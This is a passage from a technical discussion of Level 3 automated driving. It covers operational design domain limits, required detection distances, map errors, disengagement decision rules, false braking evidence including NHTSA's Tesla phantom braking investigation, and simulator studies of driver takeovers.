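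*Unspecified edges* are conditions that the developers never considered. For example, a road crew may finish for the day and take away its cones and signs but leave both sets of lines. The motorway is the right type, the weather is fine and the camera can detect lane markings on both sides. The car meets every limit in the table, but its software may follow the wrong lines. This is an insufficiency of specification, and no monitor can check for it because nobody has defined what to check for.

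Some developers write an ODD as a list of permitted conditions and treat everything else as outside. This still leaves some edges unspecified, because the list contains only attributes that somebody thought of. If it has no entry for contradictory lane markings, for example, the monitor does not check for them.

A partial remedy is to monitor the capabilities the car needs instead of the conditions that might reduce them. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes fallback as something the car activates when it can no longer meet the requirements derived from the ODD. If one requirement is to detect vehicles 150 metres ahead, a monitor of the actual detection range could respond to smoke from a burning field even if nobody had listed smoke. The monitor would not help with the double lines, because the car detects them clearly.

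### How far ahead the car must detect an edge

A Level 3 car has to warn its user, wait for a response and still have room to stop if none comes. At speed *v*, with a warning time *t* and a deceleration *a*, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a car travels 361 metres during a ten-second warning. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. To stop before the edge of its operational design domain, the car must therefore detect it about 524 metres ahead.

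Both values come from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems on motorways. The car must usually wait at least ten seconds before beginning an MRM, and it should normally decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The minimum distance at which the regulation requires sensors to reliably detect a target ahead is much shorter than 524 metres.

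| Speed | Ten-second warning | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The figures are rounded, and the 83 metres is interpolated between the regulation's values for 90 and 100 km/h. The minimum ranges are short because they are meant to let the car stop for an obstacle, braking at 5 m/s², and they leave no time for a handover. Stopping from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres, so the minimum range at that speed leaves roughly half a second to react.

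If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects cones at the limit of its 150-metre range and holds its speed, it reaches them in 4.2 seconds. If it immediately brakes at 4 m/s², it reaches them after 6.5 seconds, still moving at about 37 km/h. Better sensors help, but makers of long-range car radars advertise ranges of around 300 metres, which the car would cover in 8.3 seconds at 130 km/h. Recognising a row of cones is also harder than detecting that something is there. For 150 metres to cover both the warning and the stop, the car would have to drive at no more than about 47 km/h.

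A mapped motorway exit easily allows 524 metres of warning. Roadworks may too, because crews usually put up signs well before the cones, and a camera that reads them can detect the edge much earlier. But a lorry may hide a sign, and a crew dealing with a sudden pothole may have put out very few signs.

Because a car cannot brake at 5 m/s² on every surface, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its "actual deceleration capability". That capability depends on road friction, which the car cannot measure directly until it brakes hard, so in practice it has to adapt its speed to an estimate.

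### Planned and unplanned events

UN Regulation No. 157 distinguishes two kinds of event that require a takeover request, which it calls a transition demand. A *planned event*, such as leaving the motorway, is known in advance, for example when the driver activates the system. An *unplanned event* is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". Examples are road construction, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

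For a planned event, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, this requires the 524 metres given above. For an unplanned event, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the event. The regulation has a general requirement to allow enough time for a safe transition, but it sets no minimum distance at which the car must detect an unplanned event.

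Roadworks are a planned event for a car whose map already shows them, and an unplanned event otherwise. A more up-to-date map can therefore give the user several more seconds to take over, without any change to the sensors.

Unspecified edges fit neither definition, since nobody could have assumed that they were very likely. The regulation does require the system to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to transfer control. It also requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation that will trigger a request, and an approval authority can realistically examine this list. No system can meet the first requirement if it is taken literally, and a system could meet the second and still miss the double lines.

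Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gives advance warning of a known edge such as a tunnel. The driver's display shows the remaining distance, and lights on the steering wheel turn yellow as the car approaches, then red if the user does not react. When the system detects most other limits, it asks the user to take over immediately.

### When the map is wrong

If a map lacks new roadworks, the car drives out of its ODD without an early warning. If the map still shows roadworks that have ended, the car requests a needless takeover.

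More frequent updates reduce both errors. Suppose crews change the lanes somewhere on a 50-kilometre commute once every 200 days on average, and the changes occur independently. The probability that a map of age T days has missed at least one change is

P = 1 − e^(−T/200)

This gives 3.4% for a week-old map and 0.5% for a day-old one. Even with day-old maps, a driver who makes the trip every working day would meet an unmapped change about once a year. That is too often to ignore, and in a large fleet some car is always the first to reach an unmapped change.

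The car can also compare its map with its sensor data. If the map shows three lanes and the camera finds two, the map is probably out of date, though a dirty lens or a row of lorries could produce the same mismatch. This check works only within sensor range, so the car detects the error 150 or 300 metres from the roadworks instead of 524. It can then report the change to the manufacturer, which helps the cars behind it.

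According to its online manual, Mercedes-Benz can temporarily block an approved route section for Drive Pilot after unforeseen events. This turns an unplanned event into a planned one for every car that receives the message. The US version needs a mobile internet connection to activate, which keeps traffic and map data current but makes the system unavailable if the connection fails beforehand.

### Flicker at the boundary

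Conditions often hover near an ODD limit. Suppose the system may operate only above 3 °C, the air is at exactly 3 °C and the thermometer has some random error. About half the readings will be above the limit. Without a safeguard, the system would repeatedly disengage and become available again, and the user might have to take over several times in a few minutes.

The usual engineering remedy is *hysteresis*, meaning separate thresholds for exit and entry. The system could disengage at 3 °C and become available again only at 4.5 °C. If the true temperature is 3 °C, a reading of 4.5 °C requires an error of five standard deviations, which occurs about once in 3.5 million readings if the errors follow a normal distribution. A minimum waiting time has a similar effect and works better for showers, where the rain actually stops and starts.

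The gap between the entry and exit limits must lie inside the ODD. Leaving the entry limit at 3 °C and moving the exit limit to 1.5 °C would also stop the system from repeatedly switching on and off, but the car would drive itself in conditions outside its specification. Keeping the gap inside the ODD reduces availability, because the system stays off between 3 and 4.5 °C even though it could operate there.

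UN Regulation No. 157 prevents the worst form of flicker. A takeover request ends only when the driver deactivates the system or a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) starts, so a brief improvement in the weather cannot cancel it. The system then becomes active again only if the driver deliberately reactivates it, and after an MRM the driver must first restart the vehicle.

These rules stop the car from resuming control by itself, but it can still offer to. In Drive Pilot, white lamps on the steering wheel light up as soon as the system is available again, and the user can reactivate it. On a day of scattered showers, a user who accepts every offer could have repeated handovers. An entry threshold with a margin would reduce the number of both offers and exits.

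### Limits for the car and limits for the network

An operational design domain defined by roads and weather applies to the whole car, but the neural network inside it may have different limits. Light rain, dusk and worn lane markings could each be acceptable on their own, yet the network could miss most vehicles when all three occur together.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), whose test case is camera-based aircraft landing, treats this mismatch as a central difficulty. Some ODD monitors check high-level conditions such as the vehicle's state and surroundings, while others check whether the data lie within the ranges and distributions for which developers built the network. These two boundaries do not always coincide. The paper also points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in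 which a component has to work. For example, they use a network to recognise lorries because they cannot describe everything a lorry might look like. An exact ODD for the network is therefore almost inherently difficult to specify.

One response is to learn the limits from data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) does for AI-based systems in general. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this approach to an object detector. The method searches the training data for conditions under which the detector works reliably, expresses them as a human-readable ODD, and uses that ODD to predict unreliable perception while the car is driving. The paper compares this monitor with both readable models (decision trees) and opaque ones (neural networks).

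The monitor uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. A rule might be "if the rain is heavy and the light is low, detection is unreliable". If the rain is heavy to degree 0.6 and the light is low to degree 0.7, the rule is commonly taken to apply to the smaller degree, 0.6. This handles combinations of conditions better than a table of separate limits, and the monitor's output doesn't jump at an arbitrary amount of rain.

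Readable rules matter for the safety case because engineers can inspect and challenge them. They can also show that the network's limits are narrower than the car's. However, the rules can include only conditions recorded in the data. If no label distinguishes one set of lane markings from two, the rules cannot specify a limit that depends on that difference.

### The ODDs of two Level 3 cars

Two Level 3 systems that reached private customers had very narrow ODDs. The table gives the limits of the model year 2025 US version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which worked only in Germany. The BMW limits come from BMWBlog's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) and Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*.

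| | Drive Pilot | Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Approved divided highways with at least two lanes | Approved motorway sections |
| Top speed | 65 km/h (40 mph) | 60 km/h |
| Traffic | Needs a vehicle ahead at a suitable distance | Slow-moving traffic |
| Roadworks | Excluded on detection | Excluded |
| Weather | No precipitation or low temperatures | No rain, and no wintry weather below 3 °C |
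| Darkness | Excluded | Allowed |
| Other limits | Tunnels, pedestrians near the lane, emergency vehicles | Toll plazas |

Drive Pilot's conditions also cover the user and the car. The system may be unavailable if the user wears extremely dark or polarised sunglasses, because a camera has to see their eyes. It may also be unavailable if the car has a roof rack or too little washer fluid. The sunglasses rule could matter in low sun, when the user is most likely to put on sunglasses and may soon have to take over.

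The edges of the operational design domain can also change after a car is sold. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz's US company announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones (MBUSA, 2025). A user who had learned that automated driving always ends at traffic cones would have to unlearn it. When the California DMV approved Drive Pilot, its permit excluded all construction zones, so a legal limit can be stricter than a technical one.

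BMW no longer offers its system. According to Auto.cz, BMW sold it from 2024 to mid-2026. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported in November that BMW had dropped the option with the facelifted 7 Series. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said that too few customers were buying it, though the company is still developing Level 3.

Mercedes-Benz has left Drive Pilot out of its newest S-Class in the US. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Before the car arrived, WardsAuto reported that the company would work on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* later reported a plan to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4 some time after 2030.

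Low speed limits made these systems hard to sell, but they also made the edge of the operational design domain easier to handle. At 60 km/h, a full warning and a stop take 201 metres, which is within the range of a good radar. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant costs less and drives at up to 130 km/h, where a full warning and a stop would take 524 metres. It can manage without detecting the edge that far ahead only because the driver has to watch for it. A Level 4 car doesn't have to wait for a user to take over, so at 130 km/h it needs only the 163 metres for stopping, plus the distance it covers while deciding to stop.

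## Deciding whether to continue, slow down or disengage

An automated car needs a rule for using the scores and alarms from its uncertainty, glare and ODD monitors to decide whether to continue, slow down or disengage. The right threshold for each response depends on the quality of the monitor and how much harm the response causes.

### The reject option

Researchers in pattern recognition studied a simpler form of this choice decades ago. A classifier with a *reject option* can abstain and leave a case to a person. Chow described the optimal rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises this rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the classifier's best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

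Suppose a classifier must decide whether there is a vehicle ahead, and the probability that there is one is *p*. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. The expected penalty is 1 − *p* for answering "yes" and *p* for answering "no", so the classifier should abstain when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers "yes" when *p* is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2 and abstains in between. If *c* is greater than 0.5, the classifier never abstains, because even a guess has a lower expected penalty.

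On a motorway, missing a lorry is much worse than braking hard for one that isn't there. Suppose the penalties for these errors are 100 and 1, and the penalty for abstaining is 0.5. If p is the probability that a lorry is there, the expected penalty is 100p for answering "no" and 1 − p for answering "yes", so the car should abstain whenever p is between 0.005 and 0.5. It should therefore abstain at a score of 0.02, which counted as a confident "no" when the penalties were equal. The new penalties don't help if the detector also outputs 0.02 for empty roads, because the car would then abstain almost everywhere.

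Chow's rule also assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they are not, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a car, that could mean one threshold for pedestrians and another for traffic cones.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of its inputs, for example because different objects look alike there. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike the training data. They also compare ways of building the rejector, the part that decides whether to abstain. A *separated* rejector works independently of the model, as a glare monitor does. It is easy to add to an existing system, but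 it cannot use the model's output to recognise likely mistakes. A *dependent* rejector uses that output, as an entropy alarm does, so its performance depends on the quality of the confidence measure. A car has reason to use both, since an entropy alarm cannot respond to a lorry for which the detector produced no box.

### What changes in driving

Applied to driving, the rule is to disengage when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected harm of disengaging here and now. Let *p* be the probability that the car cannot handle what lies ahead, *r* the expected harm if it continues in that case, and *h* the expected harm of a disengagement. If continuing is otherwise harmless, the car should disengage when

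pr > h, or equivalently p > h/r

The value of h varies with the driving situation, which makes the decision harder. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that suits driving because the cost of rejection, c(x), depends on the input x. On a straight, empty road under cloud, h may be very low. In low sun, the glare that blinds the camera may also dazzle the driver, so it can raise both p and h. A high uncertainty score is then not enough to justify a handover. The link between p and h is probably weaker at the roadworks, where an attentive person can usually work out which lines to follow.

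A classifier that abstains can wait for a person to review the case, but a moving car loses options as it approaches a hazard. It might have time for a handover 400 metres before a lorry in its path, but at 100 metres it can only brake or swerve. The harm of disengaging therefore depends on when the car does it, and disengaging can be a good decision early but a bad one after a delay.

In its 2019 specification, ISO describes handing over authority as a way to make a critical situation more controllable, provided that the transition is itself controllable and adds no risk to the driver. Taken literally, this would require h, the harm added by the handover, to be zero, which no handover at motorway speed could achieve. A more workable reading is that h must be small compared with the harm the handover prevents.

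### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets one hazardous insufficiency, such as blinding glare with a lorry ahead, every 10,000 km on average. Its monitor catches 90% of these and raises ten false alarms over the same distance. If the car disengages at every alarm, it disengages an average of 10.9 times per 10,000 km, and 10 of those disengagements, or about 92%, are needless.

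Without the monitor, the expected harm is r. With it, the car still misses 10% of the insufficiencies and adds the harm of 10.9 disengagements, which gives 0.1r + 10.9h. Disengaging lowers the total only if

0.9r > 10.9h, or h < 0.083r

If a disengagement does 2% as much harm as a missed insufficiency, the monitor reduces total harm from r to about 0.32r. At 5%, total harm falls to 0.65r, but at 10% it rises to 1.19r, so the car would be safer with the monitor off.

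The false alarm rate has a large effect on the result:

| False alarms per 10,000 km | Share of disengagements that are needless | Disengaging helps if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.90r |
| 1 | 53% | 0.47r |
| 10 | 92% | 0.083r |
| 100 | 99% | 0.009r |

The break-even value of h/r equals the share of disengagements that are necessary. That share is the probability that the car is in real trouble when the alarm sounds, so this is Chow's rule again.

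The calculation so far uses the same harm value for every disengagement. If a disengagement in real glare does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, because the driver is dazzled, and h is the harm of an ordinary disengagement, the limit falls from 0.083r to 0.062r. If the false alarms also occur mostly in dense traffic, where each does three times the ordinary harm, the limit falls further, to 0.026r. Traffic has a larger effect than glare in this example because needless disengagements far outnumber necessary ones.

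A monitor can also pass this test overall while some of its alarms do more harm than good. Suppose that, per 10,000 km, its strong alarms detect 0.7 insufficiencies and include 1 false alarm, while its weak alarms detect 0.2 insufficiencies and include 9 false alarms. With h at 0.05r, disengaging at every alarm gives a total of 0.65r. Disengaging only at strong alarms gives 0.39r, even though the car misses 30% of the insufficiencies instead of 10%. Developers who judge a monitor by its detection rate alone would choose the worse setting.

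This calculation depends on r and h, which are hard to measure because r depends on rare crashes and a developer may have only a few hundred handovers from which to estimate h. It can still rule out some disengagement policies. For example, if a monitor raises 100 false alarms per 10,000 km, disengaging at each one makes sense only if a disengagement is less than a hundredth as harmful as a missed insufficiency.

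### Waiting for several alarms

The cheapest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several in a row. Suppose the monitor checks the image ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks on a clear road. At 100 km/h, 10,000 km takes 100 hours, or 3.6 million checks. In real glare, the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of checks. If each check is independent of the others, the results are roughly as follows:

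| Alarms in a row needed | False alarms per 10,000 km | Average wait in real glare | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 s | 11 m |
| 5 | Fewer than 0.001 | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.9 s | 56 m |

Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all the false alarms for 8 metres of extra travel if errors in successive images were independent, but they are not. A flash of sun between two bridges might last half a second and affect five checks in a row, so it would get past the filters in the first three rows. The filter has to be longer than the harmless disturbances the car commonly meets, which adds tens of metres of travel.

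The delay grows faster than the length of the filter because one missed check restarts the count. A rule that needs eight alarms in the last ten checks allows up to two misses. At the same 90% rate, ten checks in real glare would satisfy that rule 93% of the time, compared with 35% for a rule that needs ten alarms out of ten.

How long a car can safely delay its response depends on the situation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h from 117.5 metres away. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short, but it can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. They calculate that, with the worst timing, a collision becomes possible if a detection error interrupts the braking for more than 1.97 seconds in total. Above 3.57 seconds, the collision could fall into the highest of their four severity classes.

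If the interruption comes at the very start of the approach, the car can continue at 54 km/h for about 6.9 seconds and still stop with full braking. Two seconds of filtering is therefore harmless early in the approach but can use up the whole margin later. Ideally, the filter would get shorter as the car gets closer to an obstacle, but a car that hasn't detected the lorry can't measure its distance from it.

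### Responses short of disengagement

Besides the two choices in the break-even calculation, the car can continue in a degraded mode. ISO's 2019 specification gives an example very close to the low-sun case, in which reflected afternoon sunlight blinds the camera and operation continues "with restricted authority using radar and other sensors". In another example, a snowstorm blinds all the sensors, so the system asks the driver to take over.

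| Response | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Shorter stopping distance and more time to decide | Vehicles behind catch up |
| Larger gap to the vehicle ahead | The car can notice braking later and still stop | Other drivers move into the gap |
| No lane changes | The car does not have to judge gaps in the next lane | It cannot go round a blocked lane |
| Change of route | The car avoids a known stretch of glare or roadworks | The trip is longer, and the other road has its own risks |

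The gap a car needs depends on how long it takes to detect that the vehicle ahead is braking. If both vehicles brake equally hard from 108 km/h, a delay of half a second uses up 15 metres. If haze increases the delay to two seconds, the car needs 60 metres. Changing route has to happen much earlier, and it works only for conditions the car can predict, such as the position of the sun.

An intermediate response also changes when the car should disengage. The table below gives illustrative harm for three responses, in arbitrary units.

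| Response | Harm if the car cannot handle what lies ahead | Harm if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 20 | 0.2 |
| Disengage | 10 | 2 |

If the car can only continue or disengage, it should disengage once the probability of trouble exceeds about 2%. If it can also slow down, it should continue below 0.25%, slow down between 0.25% and 15%, and disengage above 15%. A good degraded mode, in which the car slows down, therefore makes most disengagements unnecessary, including many that would be justified without it. If the driver is dazzled and the harm of disengaging in real trouble rises from 10 to 25, slowing down is better than disengaging at every probability of trouble.

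Different responses can also use different filters. A needless slowdown does little harm, so the car can slow after three alarms in a row but wait for ten before it requests a takeover. Because it has already slowed, it covers less distance during the longer wait than it would have at its original speed.

In the road-worker simulation by Peng and colleagues, the car kept driving and left more space around an object it could not identify. This gives some support for intermediate responses, but the experiment did not compare this manoeuvre with slowing down or handing over control.

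### When slowing down restores safety

A car is driving too fast for its sensors if it cannot stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If that distance is *d*, the car takes *t* seconds to react and it brakes at *a*, its highest safe speed is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With a reaction time of half a second, the limits are:

| Detection distance | Highest safe speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² |
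|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 90 m | 108 km/h | 90 km/h |

Suppose fog reduces the detection distance to 60 metres. A car travelling at 108 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay hits a stopped lorry at about 68 km/h. At 86 km/h, it stops just in time. Slowing down by 22 km/h in the fog therefore prevents a severe crash without requiring a person to take over.

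However, the car needs time to slow down. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it takes 3 seconds and 81 metres to go from 108 to 86 km/h, and until then it is driving too fast for its sensors. Slowing therefore works better in gradually thickening fog than in a sudden dust cloud, where the car would have to brake harder.

Slowing down also works only if the car can still detect some of the road ahead. If the sun has saturated the part of the image showing the lane ahead, the camera's detection distance there is zero, and so is the highest safe speed. The car then has to rely on another sensor, and d becomes the distance at which that sensor can reliably detect a stopped lorry. At the roadworks, the car can see far enough but may follow the wrong lines. Driving slowly would make a mistake there less severe and leave more time to correct it, but it would not identify the valid lines.

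Slowing down adds a risk of being hit from behind. If the automated car slows from 108 to 86 km/h at 2 m/s² and the driver behind does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 9 metres. That is harmless if the other car was following 60 metres behind, but a 15-metre gap would shrink to 6 metres.

If the driver behind does not react, they hit the slower car after about 11.5 seconds, with a speed difference of 22 km/h. Slowing to 46 km/h at the same deceleration is more dangerous, because the driver behind would hit the car after 7.7 seconds, with a speed difference of 56 km/h.

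When an automated car slows down because of fog, other drivers will probably slow down too, so speed differences stay small. When it slows down because of a problem with its own camera, the surrounding traffic has no reason to slow down, and the risk of a rear-end collision is higher.

### How much false braking is acceptable

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) poses the same problem, because it brakes hard when it predicts a collision and a false activation can cause a rear-end crash. In an annex to its 2019 specification, ISO shows how developers could work out an acceptable rate of false activations. ISO's 2021 draft still lists an example on this subject.

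In the example, the system brakes when three conditions are all met: the probability that an object exists exceeds one threshold, the probability of a collision exceeds another, and the time left before the collision is below a third. It works between 5 and 80 km/h, can brake at up to 0.9 g, and can reduce the speed by at most 50 km/h. The safety goal is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. Deceleration builds up at no more than 15 m/s³, so the car slows by at most about 3 km/h in that time.

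The method then has three main steps:

1. **Simulate false activations.** Two cars drive at the same speed, and the one in front brakes for no reason. The simulation draws the distance between them and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions. The output is P, the share of false activations that end in a collision at a given speed.
2. **Find the existing rate of rear-end collisions.** If N cars each drive K kilometres a year and have A collisions a year in that speed range, the distance between collisions is NK/A. Developers multiply this by an assurance coefficient, C, as a safety margin.
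3. **Combine the two.** The car may have at most one false activation every P × C × NK/A kilometres.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 million cars each drive 12,500 km a year and together have 50,000 rear-end collisions a year in the relevant speed range. That is one collision every 10 million km. If 10% of false activations cause a collision and C is 1, the limit is one false activation every million km. The monitor in the break-even calculation raised a false alarm every 1,000 km, a thousand times as often. A car could not use emergency braking in response to such a monitor, but it might slow down gently.

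With C equal to 1, a system exactly at the limit would cause as many rear-end collisions as happen already. The total would rise unless AEB prevented at least as many as it caused. It may well do so, but the calculation leaves out the collisions it prevents. A larger C reduces the permitted harm but does not show that the system is beneficial overall.

Another example in the 2019 specification shows that developers can make false activations less harmful instead of less frequent. Radar can mistake a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can for an obstacle, so the developers limit how long or how hard the car brakes. They then remove every known false trigger except a moving drinks can, which they accept because one rarely crosses a car's path.

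The average risk can also be acceptable while the risk at one location is not. ISO requires that no specific scenario be systematically unacceptable, and gives the example of a structure that always makes the AEB brake excessively. The same applies to disengagement. If every car in a fleet requests a takeover at one bridge, the average rate may be tiny, but the drivers behind those cars face the hazard every day.

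NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, the text of a final US rule for light vehicles, also includes procedures to test for false activation. It reports nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in the US in 2019, so a system that brakes too rarely also puts people at risk.

### Unneeded braking in Teslas

The US investigation PE22002 provides field evidence about needless slowdowns. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency opened it on 16 February 2022 after 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It concerned sudden braking, which drivers call "phantom braking", while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was engaged. It did not cover AEB, a separate system in these cars.

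NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions and described the demonstrated hazard as low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

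This suggests that a short, needless slowdown does little harm when an attentive driver can cancel it. If the 25,900 reports were a random sample of separate events, the absence of crashes would put the crash risk below about one in 8,600 per event, with 95% confidence. If a missed insufficiency led to a crash one time in ten, the break-even crash rate would be about one in 120 responses, and the risk from slowdowns like these would be well below it.

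The reports are not a random sample, however, because drivers choose whether to complain. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with publicity, including news of its own investigation. A driver who hit a braking Tesla from behind might not have known that the braking was automatic, and the crash would then appear in the statistics as ordinary tailgating.

Complaints fell sharply. NHTSA counts 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closure. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, which may explain part of the fall. The complaint figures do not show whether the updates also made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles.

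PE22002 is also weak evidence about handovers. The drivers were already supposed to be watching the road and only had to press the accelerator. A Level 3 user who has been reading has to work out what is happening and take over the whole driving task, so a needless takeover request could do considerably more harm than a needless slowdown.

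## Handing control to a human driver

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request in low sun, the outcome depends on a driver who may have been reading a moment earlier. The driver has to complete several steps before the handover is finished.

| Step | What the user does in low sun | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the tone or sees the warning | Loud music, or a silent warning outside their view |
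| Look up | Moves their eyes from a tablet to the road | The sun dazzles them |
| Get ready | Puts the tablet down, grips the wheel, finds the pedals | There is nowhere to put the tablet |
| Understand | Finds the lorry and the traffic around the car | The glare hides the lorry from them too |
| Choose | Decides whether to brake or change lane | They choose before checking the next lane |
| Act | Presses a pedal or turns the wheel | They do it too hard, or the car ignores the input |
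| Settle | Steadies the car and checks the mirrors | The car weaves, or someone hits it from behind |

The steps overlap, since the hands can move while the eyes search. Most experiments measure only up to the "act" step. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines *takeover time* as the interval between the request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. A short takeover time can therefore include a dangerous response, such as swerving into an occupied lane after two seconds. *Takeover quality* is how well the person drives afterwards, for example how hard they brake and whether they check the mirrors.

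### How far the car travels during a handover

Suppose the car in low sun is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). It takes two seconds to detect and confirm the glare, the driver takes three seconds to respond, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Phase | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects and confirms the glare | 2 s | 60 m |
| The driver responds to the request | 3 s | 90 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |
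| Total | 10 s | 225 m |

If the lorry is 200 metres ahead when the glare begins, the car hits it at about 62 km/h, even though the detector works and the driver responds in roughly average time.

The car can recover some of this distance by slowing down while it waits. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the three seconds the driver takes to respond, it covers 81 metres instead of 90 and has slowed to 24 m/s when the driver takes over. The final braking then takes 48 metres instead of 75, so the total falls to 189 metres and the car stops 11 metres short of the lorry. In this example, slowing gently during the handover saves more distance than cutting the driver's response time by one second.

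### Faster reactions and worse driving

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared five and seven seconds of warning in a BMW driving simulator with a moving base. Thirty-two BMW employees, with an average age of 28, rode in an automated car at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They worked on a visual search task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request.

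After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. Each person experienced this once, so no one could learn from an earlier attempt. A separate group drove the same route manually, without a warning. After exclusions, the comparison covered 28 people in the automated groups and 13 who drove manually.

| Average | 5 s before the crash site | 7 s before the crash site |
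|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration, automated group | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Acceleration, manual group | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and sideways forces, so high values mean a violent manoeuvre. People who took over from automation produced two to three times the acceleration of manual drivers. Even the group with seven seconds of warning drove more violently than the manual drivers with only five.

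Drivers who had seven seconds instead of five waited at least one second longer before acting. They used the rest of the extra time for the manoeuvre, braked less often and started their lane changes earlier. In the five-second group, three people made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to crashes in both groups.

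A five-second warning can also be too short for drivers who react more slowly than average. At 120 km/h, the wreck is 167 metres away when the request sounds. A driver who starts braking after the average 2.06 seconds and slows at 6 m/s² stops after about 161 metres. A driver whose reaction is slower by one standard deviation (0.34 seconds) needs about 173 metres and hits the wreck unless they brake harder or steer.

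The groups were small, and the difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that automation worsens the first moments of driving than that two more seconds improve them.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied the "choose" step more closely. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses of different decisions, such as following or ignoring a suggestion to avoid another car. Then, in two simulator studies with 54 participants each, they compared people's decisions with the best ones according to such ratings. When people had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their decisions were close to the best ones. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever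 the system suggested.

Those participants were responding to a system's suggestions, so 3.5 seconds can't be taken as a safe warning time for a full handover. But the pattern fits the heavy braking in the earlier experiment. A driver who has no time to weigh up the options brakes, and on a motorway in low sun that may prevent a collision with the lorry ahead but cause one with the car behind.

### What 129 studies found about takeover time

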